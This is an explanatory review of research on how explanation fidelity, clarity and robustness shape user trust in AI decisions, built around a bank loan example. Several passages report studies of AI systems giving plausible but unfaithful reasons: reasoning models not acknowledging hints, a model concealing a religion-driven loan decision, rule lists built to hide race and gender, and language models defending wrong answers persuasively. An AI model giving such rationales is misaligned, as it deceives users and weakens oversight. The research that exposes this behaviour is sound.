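# How explanation quality and robustness shape user trust in AI decisions

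## What explanation quality, robustness and trust mean

Explainable AI is machine learning research on how to show people why a model produced a particular output. Lenders, employers and hospitals use models to grade, rank and diagnose, and many of these models are too large for anyone to find the reasons for an output by inspecting them. Developers therefore attach an explanation to the output, often in the hope that users will trust it more. Whether users do, and whether they should, depends partly on how good the explanation is. It may also depend on robustness, which is roughly whether the output and its explanation stay the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter.

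A bank might use a model to grade loan applications from 0 to 100 and lend at 60 or above. For one application, the loan officer sees a grade of 48, the word "decline" and the three main reasons: high debt relative to income, a short time in the current job, and low savings. The officer can accept the grade or overrule it.

### Kinds of explanation

The officer's three reasons are an example of feature attribution, which scores each part of the input (each "feature") by its influence on the output. LIME and SHAP are the two best-known methods for computing these scores.

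*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a model's decision using only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of a limited number of features to the outputs, counting the copies more heavily the more they resemble the original. If the cap is three features, their weights are the officer's three reasons. Formally, LIME picks the explanation g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how poorly g approximates the model f in the neighbourhood π of this application, and Ω measures how complicated g is. Because the fit is local, weights that describe the model well near this applicant may be quite wrong for another one.

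The altered copies are random, so a second run can produce somewhat different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to that noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, shares out a gap. Say the average grade is 62. This applicant's 48 leaves 14 points to account for. Now shrink the model to two features, debt and time in job. If the program knows only the debt, the expected grade is 50; if it knows only the job, 58; if it knows both, 48. Adding debt first gives debt −12 and leaves −2 for the job. Adding the job first gives the job −4 and leaves −10 for debt. SHAP averages over the two orders, so debt gets −11 and the job −3, and the two sum to exactly −14.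 With M features the rule is the same:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M

where φ₀ is the average output and each φ after it is one feature's share. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one set of shares adds up in this way and also meets two further conditions: an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when its contribution to the model rises. Exact calculation is expensive, so software approximates it, often by assuming that the features vary independently. Debt and income plainly do not.

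A list of weights also does not in itself let a reader predict the output for a different input, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* The declined applicant would like to make that prediction. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to differ. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refused a loan to an applicant earning £30,000 a year but would have granted it if the applicant had earned £45,000. Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest change that gets the other result, with everything else held constant. There may be several such changes, and the smallest is not always the most useful, since an applicant can pay off a credit card but cannot choose to be older.

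Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and they argue that none of this requires knowing the model's internals. However, a statement that an applicant would have got a loan with a higher income describes only the model, and leaves open whether a higher income makes anyone more likely to repay.

Language models offer another kind of explanation, a rationale written in ordinary prose. Some models write it after the answer and some before it, as a "chain of thought". It reads like a colleague's explanation, but it is not guaranteed to match the computation behind the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that training on human feedback may even make a match less likely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured one sort of mismatch. He planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and looked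 at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Across 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% and 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. These rates also depend on how the cases are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates spread over 12.9 percentage points.

### Fidelity, plausibility and clarity

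"Explanation quality" covers several properties, and an explanation can have one without the others. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sharply distinguishes the two and criticizes researchers for repeatedly conflating them. Clarity is how little effort a reader needs to understand the explanation. Subhash and colleagues found that what one paper calls robustness, another calls stability or even fidelity.

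*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. The researchers had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications and compared their decisions on pairs of applications that differed in one respect. One pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. Neither rationale cited religion. Both discussed the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, which was identical in the two versions. Claude treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern when it rejected the application and as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved it. A loan officer who read only one of the rationales would probably have found it sensible.

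Over the whole set, that model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The effect is small, and the other six models cited religion too often for the test to count its influence as hidden. The method also relies on another language model to write the altered applications, and Arcuschin and colleagues accept that some alterations may have changed more than intended. Still, the case shows why one application is not enough to check an explanation, since the omission becomes visible only when someone compares the pair.

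An explanation can also be faithful but unclear. Suppose the bank's model were a weighted sum of 400 entries, and the officer's screen showed all 400 weights. The explanation would be perfectly faithful, but the officer still couldn't tell the applicant why the bank had said no. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about models with hundreds or thousands of contributing features, and they use the two terms in LIME's formula to balance fidelity against simplicity. Cutting the 400 weights to three makes the screen readable but loses information.

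Causal clarity is the narrower matter of how well an explanation shows what produced a decision and what would change it ("produced" can mean more than one thing). The three reasons on the officer's screen may be faithful and easy to read but still omit how much debt the applicant would have to pay off to change the decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg think people like the officer cannot judge an explanation's fidelity by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to follow the answers that came with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. An unfaithful explanation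 can therefore be useful, so better decisions don't prove fidelity. Researchers have to test fidelity indirectly, for instance by deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Different tests can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still treats measuring fidelity as an open problem.

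### Stable decisions and stable reasons

Robustness can describe a system's decisions or its explanations. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, define robustness as a system's ability to work correctly under uncertainty, such as small changes to the input. Output robustness in the narrower sense is the degree to which the decision stays the same under small or irrelevant changes, whether or not it is correct. A model that declines everyone is therefore fully robust in this sense. Explanation robustness is the degree to which the explanation stays the same under such changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, made it measurable by comparing how much the explanation changes with how much the input changes.

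Suppose a clerk re-enters an application and rounds the income to the nearest £10. Four things can happen.

| | Reasons stay the same | Reasons change |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision stays the same** | The grade is 48 both times. Debt, time in job and savings remain the three reasons. | The grade is 48 both times. The reasons switch from debt, time in job and savings to postcode, number of credit cards and purpose of the loan. |
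| **Decision changes** | The grade moves from 59.9 to 60.1, and "decline" becomes "approve". The same three features carry almost the same weights. | The grade jumps from 45 to 70. Debt was the main reason for the refusal; time in job is the main reason for the approval. |

A model's explanation can change even when its decision stays the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that the two versions were mostly indistinguishable to the eye. The classifier named the same breed with a probability of 0.7308 for one version and 0.7307 for the other, yet the maps of which pixels mattered looked very different. They searched for the worst case, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. But random noise added to images of handwritten digits also changed the explanations considerably while barely changing the predicted probability. LIME and SHAP gave stable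 explanations for a simple linear model but erratic ones for a small neural network. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) also reports that most explanation methods are unstable even where the underlying model is stable.

If a decision flips but the stated reasons don't change, the flip may be harmless, since some applicants will be close to any cut-off. It may also be a warning that the explanation is unfaithful. In the religion case, the decision flipped but the rationale still cited the same ratio, whereas a faithful explanation would have named what differed.

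A faithful explainer can give different reasons for two near-identical cases even when the model makes the same decision in both. *ExSum* (2022) illustrates this with a decision tree. Suppose the tree first checks whether the applicant has spent three years in the job. Applicants with 2.99 and 3.01 years go down different branches, where the tree may use quite different features, yet both may be refused. A faithful explanation should give them different reasons, and an explainer that smoothed over the difference would be stable but wrong. The example counters an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe in the literature, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only when its reasoning is similar. Under that assumption, an explainer that gave these two applicants different reasons would have to be unfaithful. So when the reasons change but the decision doesn't, the officer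 can't tell from the screen whether the explainer is wrong or is correctly reporting a model whose reasoning changes abruptly.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how robust an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model wants to see every influence on its output, including the erratic ones, while someone trying to understand both the model and what it models, such as lending, needs the influences that stay stable across similar cases.

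These requirements apply only to changes that should not matter. If the applicant's income rises from £30,000 to £45,000, the decision should be able to change, and the reasons should change with it. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it matters. Removing one zero from a debt of £30,000 greatly changes the applicant's finances, while adding a whole sentence about religion should make no difference. Some formal definitions partly allow for this. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) counts two inputs as similar only if they are close together and the model's outputs for them are close too. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, requires similar counterfactuals only for similar inputs that got the same decision. This second requirement is also a matter of fairness, because two applicants with nearly the same finances should not be told that one needs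 another £2,000 a year and the other £15,000.

### Three meanings of trust

Self-reported trust is what people state on a rating scale, such as 1 to 7 for "I trust this system". Reliance is trust shown in behaviour, by following the AI's advice or moving towards it. The two can differ. *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found no difference in stated trust between levels of robustness, while its behavioural measure tended to rise with robustness. Studies of trust therefore need to name the measure they used. Ribeiro and colleagues also distinguish trust in a single prediction from trust in the model as a whole. A loan officer may accept one grade without wanting to use the model for all lending decisions.

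A common measure of reliance is weight of advice, which needs an estimate from the person before and after the AI's advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the officer first puts the applicant's chance of repaying at 70%, sees the model's estimate of 40%, and settles on 55%, the weight of advice is (55 − 70) / (40 − 70) = −15 / −30 = 0.5. The officer moved halfway to the model's estimate. Adopting the 40% would give 1, and staying at 70% would give 0. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, interpret values below 0 as moving away from the advice and values above 1 as overshooting it. The measure becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice, because the denominator approaches zero. Ahn and colleagues dropped cases where the gap was under 15 percentage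 points.

Weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice was good. Calibrated trust is higher when the AI is right and lower when it is wrong. Suppose the bank's model is right on 80 files out of 100, and two officers rely on it equally, each following it on 80 files and reversing it on 20. The first follows it on 64 of the files it got right and 16 of those it got wrong, as if choosing at random, and ends up right 68 times, which is worse than the model alone. The second follows it on 76 of the files it got right and only 4 of those it got wrong, and ends up right 92 times.

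Ahn and colleagues nevertheless preferred weight of advice for their own experiment, because a calibration score depends on the AI's accuracy as well as the person's behavior, and they wanted to measure only the behavior. That is reasonable for studying what influences people, but a bank deciding whether to show its officers explanations also needs the calibration score.

### Four views of what explanations do to trust

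Researchers and developers hold at least four views, which overlap in places:

- Better explanations earn more trust, because people respond to an account that is faithful and clear.
- Any convincing explanation earns trust, because people respond to plausibility and cannot see fidelity.
- Trust depends on stability, because people lose faith in a system whose decisions or reasons shift when nothing important has changed.
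- Trust should follow whether the AI is right, so an explanation succeeds when it helps people tell good advice from bad, even if it lowers their trust overall.

The dispute over fidelity is the easiest to test. An experiment could give two groups of officers equally persuasive reasons, faithful to the model for one group and invented for the other. If fidelity itself earns trust, the first group should trust the model more, at least once the officers have some experience of it, whereas if only plausibility matters, the groups should trust it equally. The stability view depends on what the officer sees, since someone who reads each file once cannot notice that the reasons are unstable. It also leaves open whether a flipped decision or a reshuffled list of reasons damages trust more, and whether a good explanation reduces the damage or makes the inconsistency easier to spot. The view that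 trust should follow accuracy is partly about what is desirable. Its supporters could accept every finding that explanations raise trust and still ask how much of the increase occurred on files where the model was wrong.

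## The view that better explanations earn more trust

Supporters of this view argue that people have good grounds for trusting a system they understand, find fair and can predict, and that a good explanation helps with all three. Suppose a loan officer's screen names high debt as the main reason for a refusal, and debt really is what lowered the applicant's grade. The officer then understands the refusal and can check it against the file. The officer can also judge whether it is fair, since debt is a reasonable ground for refusing a loan and religion is not. After a few dozen files, the officer should be able to guess roughly what grade the next applicant will get. An officer who sees only "48, decline" has none of these grounds for trust.

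Shin (2021), in *The Effects of Explainability and Causability on Perception, Trust, and Acceptance*, uses similar reasoning to model how people respond to algorithms that recommend news. Explainability concerns the reasons a system gives for its recommendations, and causability is how well people can understand those reasons. Causability comes first because it determines which properties of an explanation matter to the user. In the model, giving reasons builds trust, and understanding them gives people emotional confidence. The model is based on users' perceptions, so an explanation that seemed clear but misdescribed the algorithm could presumably build as much trust as an accurate one.

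On this view, trust should keep rising as explanations improve, from vague to clear and from inaccurate to accurate. Researchers can test this by varying whether people see an explanation, what form it takes, whether they can ask follow-up questions, or how faithful it is to the model. Comparing an explanation with no explanation tests only the most modest part of the claim, that some explanation earns more trust than none.

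### Adding an explanation

UCD Smurfit School's undated press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes a study by researchers there and at Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine an unfavourable court decision made with help from AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation. Cognitive trust, meaning confidence that the process was reliable, averaged 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Affective, or emotional, trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. If the scale runs from 1 to 7, the midpoint is 4, so the explanations moved people from distrust to near neutral.

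The explanations also made people less inclined to appeal. Their intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 after reading how the AI worked and 4.33 after reading how it had reached its recommendation. The last two figures are close, which fits poorly with the view that better explanations earn more trust. A general account of how an AI works doesn't tell people why they lost, yet it discouraged appeals almost as much as an account of the recommendation did.

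The researchers attribute 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to respect, since an explanation signals that the court takes people's need to understand the decision seriously. That supports the idea that explanations work partly through fairness. But a court can show respect by giving any explanation, and a mediocre one might show it nearly as well as a good one. The press release doesn't give the wording of the explanations or the spread of the ratings, and people who only imagine losing a case may be easier to placate than people who have lost one.

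In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) studied understanding using seven charts of the kind that LIME, SHAP and similar methods produce, on topics such as credit risk, heart attacks and factory defects. Each of the 128 participants rated every chart twice, once on its own and once with a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. Because the order could have affected the ratings, some participants started with the text and others without it.

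Participants' trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale, and their sense that they understood the model rose from 3.61 to 3.96. Trust rose in all seven scenarios, though the rise in one was not statistically significant. The results were very similar among the 75 of 128 participants who passed every attention check. In an earlier run with 63 other people and text from an older model, GPT-4o, trust rose by 0.30 points.

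Truss and colleagues then asked how much of the gain in trust went along with the gain in understanding. The text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.351 points on average. Each extra point of understanding went with 0.682 extra points of trust. Multiplying the two gives the part of the gain that runs through understanding:

0.351 × 0.682 ≈ 0.239

The total gain in this analysis was 0.255, so understanding accounts for nearly all of it. The remaining 0.016 points are indistinguishable from zero, so the text made almost no difference to trust among people whose sense of understanding didn't change.

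Supporters of the view would hope for this pattern. However, the researchers measured understanding only by asking people whether they felt they understood, on the same page as they asked about trust. Participants didn't have to answer questions about the charts or spot mistakes in them. Truss and colleagues accept that logical-sounding text may have created an illusion of understanding. The gains were largest among people who rarely used explanation tools. These people had the most to learn but may also have been the easiest to impress, so the result is consistent with either real understanding or an illusion of it.

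Besides interpreting the charts, the text mentioned accuracy improvements, because the researchers' prompt told the language model to include any reported in the studies that the charts came from. Beside a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, participants read that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That improvement is a reason to trust the system even without understanding it, and the circuit board was one of the two scenarios where trust rose most. Leaving out the accuracy figures would have better isolated the effect of the explanations on trust.

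### Changing the kind of explanation

If better explanations earn more trust, trust should depend on which explanation people see. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, gave people much the same information in three formats. Their 213 participants adjusted the settings of a simulated egg cooker, such as the egg's starting temperature and the altitude, until it produced a soft-boiled egg. The cooker came with recommended settings from Bayesian optimisation, a method that tries some settings, models the results and uses the model to choose the next ones. The researchers made the recommendations slightly wrong so that participants had to correct them.

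Everyone cooked three eggs with only the recommendations, then three more with an explanation of which settings to change and which to leave alone. One group of 71 saw the explanation as a bar chart, another as a list of rules and another as ordinary sentences. The average total on a trust questionnaire rose from 58.6 to 61.2, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The formats did not differ significantly (p = .26).

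With 71 people per format, the study could easily have missed a small difference. The groups also differed from the start. The chart group scored 60.2 before seeing the chart, higher than the 59.9 the rules group reached after seeing its rules.

The rise in trust could have causes other than the explanations themselves. The three eggs without an explanation always came first, so participants had more practice by the time they saw one. The explanation also strongly hinted at the right answer. Participants found out how each egg had turned out, and the share they got right rose from 29% to 54%, so they may have trusted the system more because they had started to succeed with it. They did agree more strongly that they understood the recommendations and the cooker, but their scores on the part of the trust questionnaire about understanding and predictability did not change significantly.

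Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, varied the content of the explanation and measured reliance instead of stated trust. Their 236 participants estimated house prices in an artificial dataset modelled on the Dutch market. One group saw no explanations and another saw SHAP scores. The other two saw counterfactual explanations, which showed what would have lowered the model's estimate by 50,000. A point counterfactual gives a single value for each feature that would have to differ, while an interval counterfactual gives a range. For a hypothetical house of 110 square metres, a point counterfactual might give a living area of 92 square metres, and an interval counterfactual a range of 88 to 96.

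The experiment had three parts:

- For 20 houses, participants saw the model's estimate with any explanation, gave their own estimate, and then learned the true price.
- For another 20, they guessed both the price and what the model would say, and only then saw the answers and any explanation.
- For the last 30, they chose whether to submit the model's estimate or their own, with no feedback. More accurate submissions improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

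In the last part, participants who had seen intervals chose the model significantly more often than those who had seen no explanations. SHAP scores and point counterfactuals made no significant difference. In half of the trials, the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house, and intervals made no significant difference in those trials either. Participants in all groups tended to choose the model when facts were hidden, perhaps because they had less to base their own estimates on.

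This is the best evidence among these studies that the content of an explanation affects trust, and it comes from choices people made with something at stake. But the case for intervals over other explanations is weaker than it looks, because the reliance results compare each group only with the one that saw no explanations. Intervals beat no explanation and points did not, but that doesn't prove that intervals beat points. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. A coefficient of 3.99 on a log-odds scale would multiply the odds of a given person choosing the model by about 54. Part of that may come from how this kind of analysis treats people who nearly always make the same choice.

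The second part of the experiment tested another step in the supporters' reasoning, that explanations help people predict the system. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they guessed the model's estimates. If intervals made people rely on the model more, they did so without making its estimates measurably easier to predict.

Only one study shows trust rising steadily as explanations become richer, and it is by far the smallest. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) built a loan-approval game with four conditions. Mean trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a list of important features, 3.87 with a more detailed explanation and 4.22 with one that participants could query. But the study had only 15 participants, each assigned to one condition. The groups therefore averaged fewer than four people,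 and one unusually trusting participant could have raised a mean considerably. The paper also gives the number of loan scenarios as 5 in one place and 15 per system in another. The differences are worth testing in a larger study, but they can't support a ranking of explanations.

Also, in the richest condition, participants could both ask questions and learn from the answers what would have changed the decision. A larger study would need to separate the benefit of asking from the benefit of getting a counterfactual explanation. Sunny's participants each used two models, one about 90% accurate and one about 65%, and they accepted the less accurate one more readily when they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it.

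These five studies mainly varied whether people saw an explanation and what kind. None of them gave some people a faithful explanation and others an unfaithful one. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they did not manipulate explanation quality. Truss and colleagues point out that their text could be wrong because the chart misrepresented the model or because the language model misread the chart, but their comparison did not include either possibility. The studies therefore provide decent evidence that explanations can raise trust, but very little that accurate explanations raise it more than inaccurate ones. Experiments with deliberately unfaithful explanations are a better test of that.

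### The objection from outcome feedback

The main objection is that people come to rely on a system by seeing it get things right, and that seeing its reasons adds little. Ahn and colleagues tested both influences in two experiments with a total of 1,511 participants. Participants first predicted whether each of 12 couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date, with two of the couples used for practice. They then saw a prediction for each couple from a model that was about 79% accurate, and could revise their own.

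Participants saw the model's prediction alone, with a SHAP chart of the factors that most influenced its predictions overall, or with a LIME chart of those that most influenced its prediction for that couple. Some participants in each group also learned, after each revision, whether the couple had gone on a second date. Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by weight of advice, or how far people moved towards the model's prediction. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the change in that measure, in standard deviations.

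| Added to the model's prediction | Experiment 1 (800 people) | Experiment 2 (711 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.16 to 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Chart of what matters overall | 0.01 to 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.26 |
| Chart of what mattered for this couple | −0.004 to 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.30 |

Feedback clearly raised reliance both times. Only one of the four results for explanations has an interval that excludes zero, and the effect of explanations also depended on how the researchers treated cases where a participant's first prediction was already close to the model's. Explanations did not measurably improve the accuracy of people's predictions, and they did not work noticeably better or worse when combined with feedback. No participant reported difficulty understanding the AI system, which suggests that the weak results were not due to the charts being too technical.

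Feedback improved accuracy significantly in only one of the two experiments, and the improvement was small next to the increase in reliance. People who got feedback also behaved more erratically. They moved past the model's prediction 21.3% of the time, compared with 8.5% for people without feedback, and moved in the opposite direction 6.6% of the time, compared with 3.2%. When people followed the model and did worse than their own first guess would have, they trusted it less on later couples and often went against it. Some of this was overreaction, because one bad outcome is weak evidence about a model that is right four times in five.

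Supporters of the view can reply that the results for explanations are stronger than they first appear, because all four intervals lie mostly above zero. Pooling the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations for the overall chart (interval 0.02 to 0.23) and 0.14 for the chart about the couple (0.03 to 0.24). The same calculation gives 0.29 for feedback. Pooling assumes that both experiments measure the same effect, and it doesn't remove the doubt about near-agreement cases. Still, it suggests a small benefit that neither experiment was large enough to establish by itself.

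Defenders of this view can also point out that feedback is often unavailable. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and it may wait years to find out about those it accepted. Feedback is easier to get in a speed-dating study, where the answer appears seconds later. A loan officer has to judge the model in some other way, and examining its explanations is one of the few options.

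Supporters can also reply that Ahn and colleagues tested two standard charts without varying how good the explanations were, so a disappointing result for those charts leaves open what a really good explanation could do. This is fair, but the court study and the study by Truss and colleagues also mostly compared having an explanation with not having one, so supporters can't dismiss the weak result for that reason and keep the strong ones.

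### How large the effect is

Atf and Lewis's (2025) meta-analysis of 90 studies, *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. They concluded that explainability contributes to trust but isn't its main source. This fits the larger experiments above reasonably well. The egg study found a rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the speed-dating experiments suggest a smaller effect. An average correlation can't show whether fidelity, clarity or the mere presence of an explanation was responsible.

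It also covers only explanations that have been tested on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI for human studies and reported the result in their title, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Many of those papers may have had other aims, so the share could be higher among papers that introduce a new kind of explanation. For counterfactual explanations, Röber and colleagues cite a figure of 7% for the share of papers proposing a method that also test it on people. The developers of most explanation methods are therefore guessing when they say their methods will make users trust a model more.

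## The view that any convincing explanation earns trust

This view starts from Jacovi and Goldberg's point that people cannot judge an explanation's fidelity by looking at it. Supporters conclude that a loan officer's trust depends on what the officer can see, which is whether there is an explanation and whether it sounds right.

The strong version of this view is that any explanation raises trust simply by being present. A weaker version requires the explanation to be plausible, so a ridiculous one could reduce trust.

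The Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion from the 1980s, may explain why. People examine an argument closely when they have the motive and ability. Otherwise they rely on surface cues, such as fluent wording, a confident tone or signs of expertise. An officer with 60 files to clear by the end of the day will probably rely on these cues for most of them.

### Explanations that contain no information

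A "placebic" explanation has the form of a reason but gives no information, just as a placebo looks like medicine but has no active ingredient. An example is "We declined this application because it did not meet our criteria for approval."

The term comes from a 1978 paper by the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. In its best-known experiment, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier, giving some a real reason, some an empty one (needing to make copies) and some none. The empty reason worked about as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than none when it was larger. The psychologists argued that people often respond to the form of a request without considering its content, but do consider the content when more is at stake. If the same is true of AI explanations, an empty explanation should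 be less likely to satisfy a loan officer who is responsible for bad loans than a volunteer in an online study.

*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Eiband and colleagues in which placebic explanations of an AI system affected trust about as much as real ones did. Two later experiments compared placebic explanations with "actionable" ones, which people could use to do better at a task. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people were as satisfied with the AI after placebic explanations as after actionable ones, but they performed substantially better with the actionable ones. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), by the same researchers, also found no significant difference in satisfaction, though people given actionable explanations scored significantly higher on the puzzles.

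These experiments suggest that people are poor judges of whether an explanation helps them. They give less support to the strong version of the view, because in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* the placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation. Satisfaction also differs from trust, since someone can enjoy working with a system and still double-check its answers.

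### Early tests with faulty explanations

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested whether faulty explanations reduce trust. They recruited 1,058 people online to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces, with about 83 people in each condition. Most conditions showed the same model's estimate of the age, and three of them added a map of which pixels had mattered:

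- The strong maps came from the model itself and mostly highlighted the eyes and the lines on the face.
- The spurious maps came from a second model. The researchers had trained it on altered photographs in which the brightness of the background gave away the age, and its maps often highlighted the background as well as the face.
- The random maps highlighted patches near the edge of the picture, whatever the picture showed.

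Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's estimate. None of the maps changed trust significantly compared with showing the estimate alone, or differed significantly from the others in its effect. The same was true when the model's estimate was poor. People did rate the random maps somewhat lower for being reasonable and easy to understand, at 4.71 out of 7, compared with 5.05 for the spurious maps and 5.37 for the strong ones. But noticing a bad map did not always matter to them. One participant complained that the model had done a poor job of recognising the face, but went along with it because "the ages sound mostly correct".

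Faulty explanations could still reduce trust, since the confidence interval for the random maps includes a drop of 1.48 years, or roughly 40% of the usual distance between people's guesses and the model's. The strong maps did not significantly raise trust, which is a bigger problem for this view. If any convincing explanation earns trust, a map that highlights wrinkles around the eyes should have earned some. A simpler reading is that people mostly ignored the maps and judged whether the age looked right. The result therefore counts against the view that better explanations earn more trust, but it gives little support to the view that any convincing explanation earns it.

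Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, found a far larger effect with explanations that matched what people wanted to see. They built a model that classified defendants as risky or not for bail decisions, using a list of if-then rules, some of which referred to race and gender. They then built a second list that closely imitated the model's outputs but replaced race and gender with factors that experts expect to matter, such as earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw the substitute rules than if they saw the real ones. If that figure compares shares of people, at most about one in ten of those who saw the real rules trusted the model.

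The substitution works because features are correlated. If a bank's model penalises a religion, and postcode and surname together largely reveal religion, then rules about postcode and surname can reproduce most of the model's decisions without showing that religion drove them. Lakkaraju and Bastani define fidelity as 1 − L(E, B), where L(E, B) is the average error when the explanation E imitates the outputs of the model B. They prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be misleading.

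They also derive a condition under which an untrustworthy model is certain to have a misleading explanation of this kind:

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

Here E is the best explanation when no feature is off limits. ε_R is the error of the best model that imitates B without the objectionable features, and ε_A is the fidelity lost by keeping those features out of that model's explanation. The limit ε₊ is the most error users will accept. Suppose users accept explanations that are wrong for up to 10% of decisions, and the terms are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. The left side is then 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.09, which is below the limit, so a misleading explanation exists. The condition assumes that users care only about which features appear and whether the explanation is accurate enough.

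The bail study contradicts the strong version of the view, since the experts did not trust the model merely because they had an explanation of it. They read the rules and reacted sharply to race and gender in them. But the study is good evidence for the weaker version, because the less truthful explanation was the one that earned their trust.

### Misleading explanations from language models

Constructing the substitute bail rules took a purpose-built algorithm, but a language model can argue for a wrong answer in ordinary prose on any subject. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam-style multiple-choice questions each. Every question came with the AI's answer and a few sentences of explanation written by a language model. Ten of the answers were right and had honest explanations. The other 30 were wrong, and the explanations defended them. The researchers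 varied the style of the explanations and filtered out those that looked least trustworthy.

Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose the main basis for their rating, such as the explanation, their own knowledge or their general attitude to AI. They chose the explanation about 65% of the time, whether it was honest or misleading. The table shows average trust for several subsets of the ratings.

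| Ratings included | Honest explanation, right answer | Misleading explanation, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Based on own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |

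Fan and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the difference is tiny and not statistically significant, but that row leaves out people who relied on what they already knew, who were the most likely to catch a wrong answer. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.37 points higher for honest explanations, which is still a small gap between right and wrong answers. In medicine and business, people trusted the wrong answers more, and on the hardest questions they did so by 0.20 points. Explanations that resembled neutral expert writing generally did better than flattering or emotional ones, as the Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts.

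The design leaves two questions open. Misleading explanations always came with wrong answers, so when trust fell, people may have been reacting to the answer rather than the explanation. Every answer also came with an explanation, so people might have trusted the wrong answers just as much without one.

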